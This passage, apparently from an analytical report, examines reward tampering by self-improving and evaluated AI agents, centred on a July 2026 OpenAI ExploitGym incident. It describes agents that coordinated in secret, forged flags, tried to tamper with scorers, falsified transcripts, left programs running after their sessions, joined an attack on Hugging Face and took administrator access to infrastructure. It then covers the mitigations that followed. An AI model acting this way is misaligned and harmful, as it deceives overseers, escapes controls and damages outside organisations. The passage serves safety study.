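| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 | Evaluation, 38% |

These rates are uncertain in both directions. Luna missed about a quarter of the inserted tampering and flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If a round contained ten harmless edits, each with an independent 6.3% chance of a false alarm, Luna would report tampering in about 48% of clean rounds. The true false-alarm rate is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues designed their harmless edits to resemble tampering, which most ordinary edits do not. The differences between systems are also informative, as the same auditor found far less tampering in AFlow than in HyperAgents. But the table does not establish that agents tampered in most rounds.

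#### Why inheritance makes it worse

When an agent edits the tests for one task, it corrupts the reward for that task, but the next task can begin with clean files. A change to a self-improving agent's harness stays in place for its descendants. The same difference appeared in REALab, where pushing the offset block corrupted one reading and pushing the base block corrupted every later one.

Inheritance also affects which agents survive. Suppose variant A solves 60% of its test tasks and records 0.60, while variant B solves 50% but contains the two lines that record 1.0. The system keeps B. All of B's descendants also record 1.0, whether they solve 30% of the tasks or 80%, so the scores no longer help the system choose between them and improvement depends on luck. The model need not be trying to get a high score, because selection would favour an accidental bug with the same effect.

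In the HyperAgents and DGM runs, some findings from the first ten rounds were still present after 80 to 100 rounds. This doesn't show that selection favoured them, since a harmless leftover can also survive if nobody removes it. Either way, a designer who lets an agent rewrite its evaluation code has abandoned the secure feedback assumption and needs a separate test that the agent can't edit.

### The July 2026 incidents

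OpenAI's agents did not have permission to access their scorer. In July 2026, the company was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. For each task, an agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a short piece of data, called a flag, as proof.

ExploitGym's developers estimated that roughly 30 to 40% of these tasks were impossible, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from another independent organisation, Redwood Research. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (about 22%), and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

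The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

#### A check that did not exist

Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a general way to forge flags within about four hours. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

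| How the agent gets the flag | True reward | Reward the agents expected | Reward from OpenAI's scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the specified weakness | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By forging it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scorer would therefore have accepted a forged flag. The agents believed it would not, so they spent days looking for ways to tamper. Some tried to replace the target software with a version they could break into. Others tried to falsify the record of their own actions or interfere with the scoring. METR found no sign that any of these efforts had produced a general way to deceive the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period it studied. OpenAI notes that none of this improved the agents' scores.

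The agents did falsify some records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or just over 7%, the record showed one command while the computer had run another. The 7% is a share of transcripts, although Ozer and colleagues describe it as the success rate of attempts at concealment. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler falsification. The falsified records did not affect the observed reward, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. They could still have misled the investigators, who relied on the transcripts to judge what the agents had done.

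#### Reaching the evaluation infrastructure

The agents' access continued to grow after 13 July. OpenAI reports that on 19 July they gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* relays an account in which the last of three successive groups of agents took over OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure. OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on 19 July, and the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

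Administrator access can make tampering easier, but it is not tampering in itself, and the July record contains no demonstrated case of an agent using it to raise its observed reward. But the agents' sandboxes are virtual machines, so by 19 July some agents controlled part of the infrastructure that evaluations depend on. The secure feedback assumption is hard to defend for any scorer that relies on the same infrastructure. OpenAI had tried to block this access, so the incident is stronger evidence than the mock file or the editable harness, where access was part of the design. It also weakens the argument that developers will simply keep models away from their reward mechanisms, because their attempts may fail.

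### What were the agents after?

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt reports that this was also the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack. They hoped records of other ExploitGym runs would reveal details of the scoring.

This resembles the test with a camera and a sheet of paper that Cohen and colleagues predicted. But each July agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not see its own score. Some therefore left behind programs that would send information about the scorer to other agents after they had submitted. The agents never discovered that the check they feared did not exist. An agent can put a lot of effort into tampering because of a false belief about its reward mechanism.

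The agents wanted to know how the scorer worked so that they could pass. Passing would serve an agent that seeks reward, one that wants to complete its assignment, and one that has simply learned never to give up. These motives predict much the same behaviour, as they do in the experiments on whether trained models seek reward.

Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit well with a selfish pursuit of reward. Several risked or sacrificed their own runs so that others could learn from the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, or told agents they had nothing to lose because they had already seen a forged flag and would fail anyway. An agent that cared only about its own score might then be indifferent to helping, but it would have no reason to volunteer. METR attributes the cooperation partly to a general inclination to help other agents. OpenAI believes this behaviour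 carried over from training in which agents were meant to work together. A few agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical, although they had the same opportunity as the rest.

Other evidence points to training on scores. The agents made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR is unsure why, but suggests they may have learned this in training, since OpenAI tries not to base rewards on a model's reasoning. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and tested the limits of their tools during one training run that contributed to the main model. Training then reinforced this behaviour. This reinforcement is enough to explain a habit of probing graders, whether or not the model represents reward as its goal.

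OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that the model did not have a fixed desire to control its scorer, although the software may also have given it fewer opportunities to do so.

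All these conclusions depend on written reasoning that may not reflect what caused the agents' actions. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. METR found that it sometimes adopted the perspective of the agents it was studying. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed a full investigation that would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the planned remedies address its cause.

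### The isolation that followed

OpenAI first removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its network and reduced standing privileges, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It reviewed jobs individually before letting them resume. It also began to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. This monitoring had not covered the July evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

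In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. The company had tested them by having its strongest models attack them, and the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these weaknesses before training begins is useful, but it also supports the argument that designers rarely know the limits of what an agent's actions can achieve.

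OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, internal use and public release. Training takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

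Ozer and colleagues tried to compare such measures in a simulation. In their model, an outside organisation suffers harm only if an agent hacks its reward, escapes, gains usable access, keeps it and avoids detection. With weak controls, harm occurred in 2.5% of simulated runs. Network isolation alone reduced the figure to 1.9%, better monitoring alone to 1.1%, and stronger controls of every kind to 0.3%. But the inputs are assumptions rather than measurements, and the ranking partly follows from the design, because monitoring affects two of the model's five stages and isolation only one.

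Cutting off an agent's internet access mainly protects outsiders. Protecting the reward channel also requires a scorer that the agent cannot reach and records that it cannot rewrite. Even then, the scorer has to accept the agent's submission, and an offline agent on an impossible task still has a reason to look for ways to cheat. If a pass earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0, any trick with some chance of success has a higher expected reward than stopping.

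OpenAI is therefore also changing what it rewards. Its new graders give credit to a model that correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely. If passing a task earned 1 and reporting a broken one earned 0.5, cheating would have to work more than half the time to be worth trying. But if the grader can't tell broken tasks from hard ones, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a hard task would earn more on average by falsely declaring it impossible.
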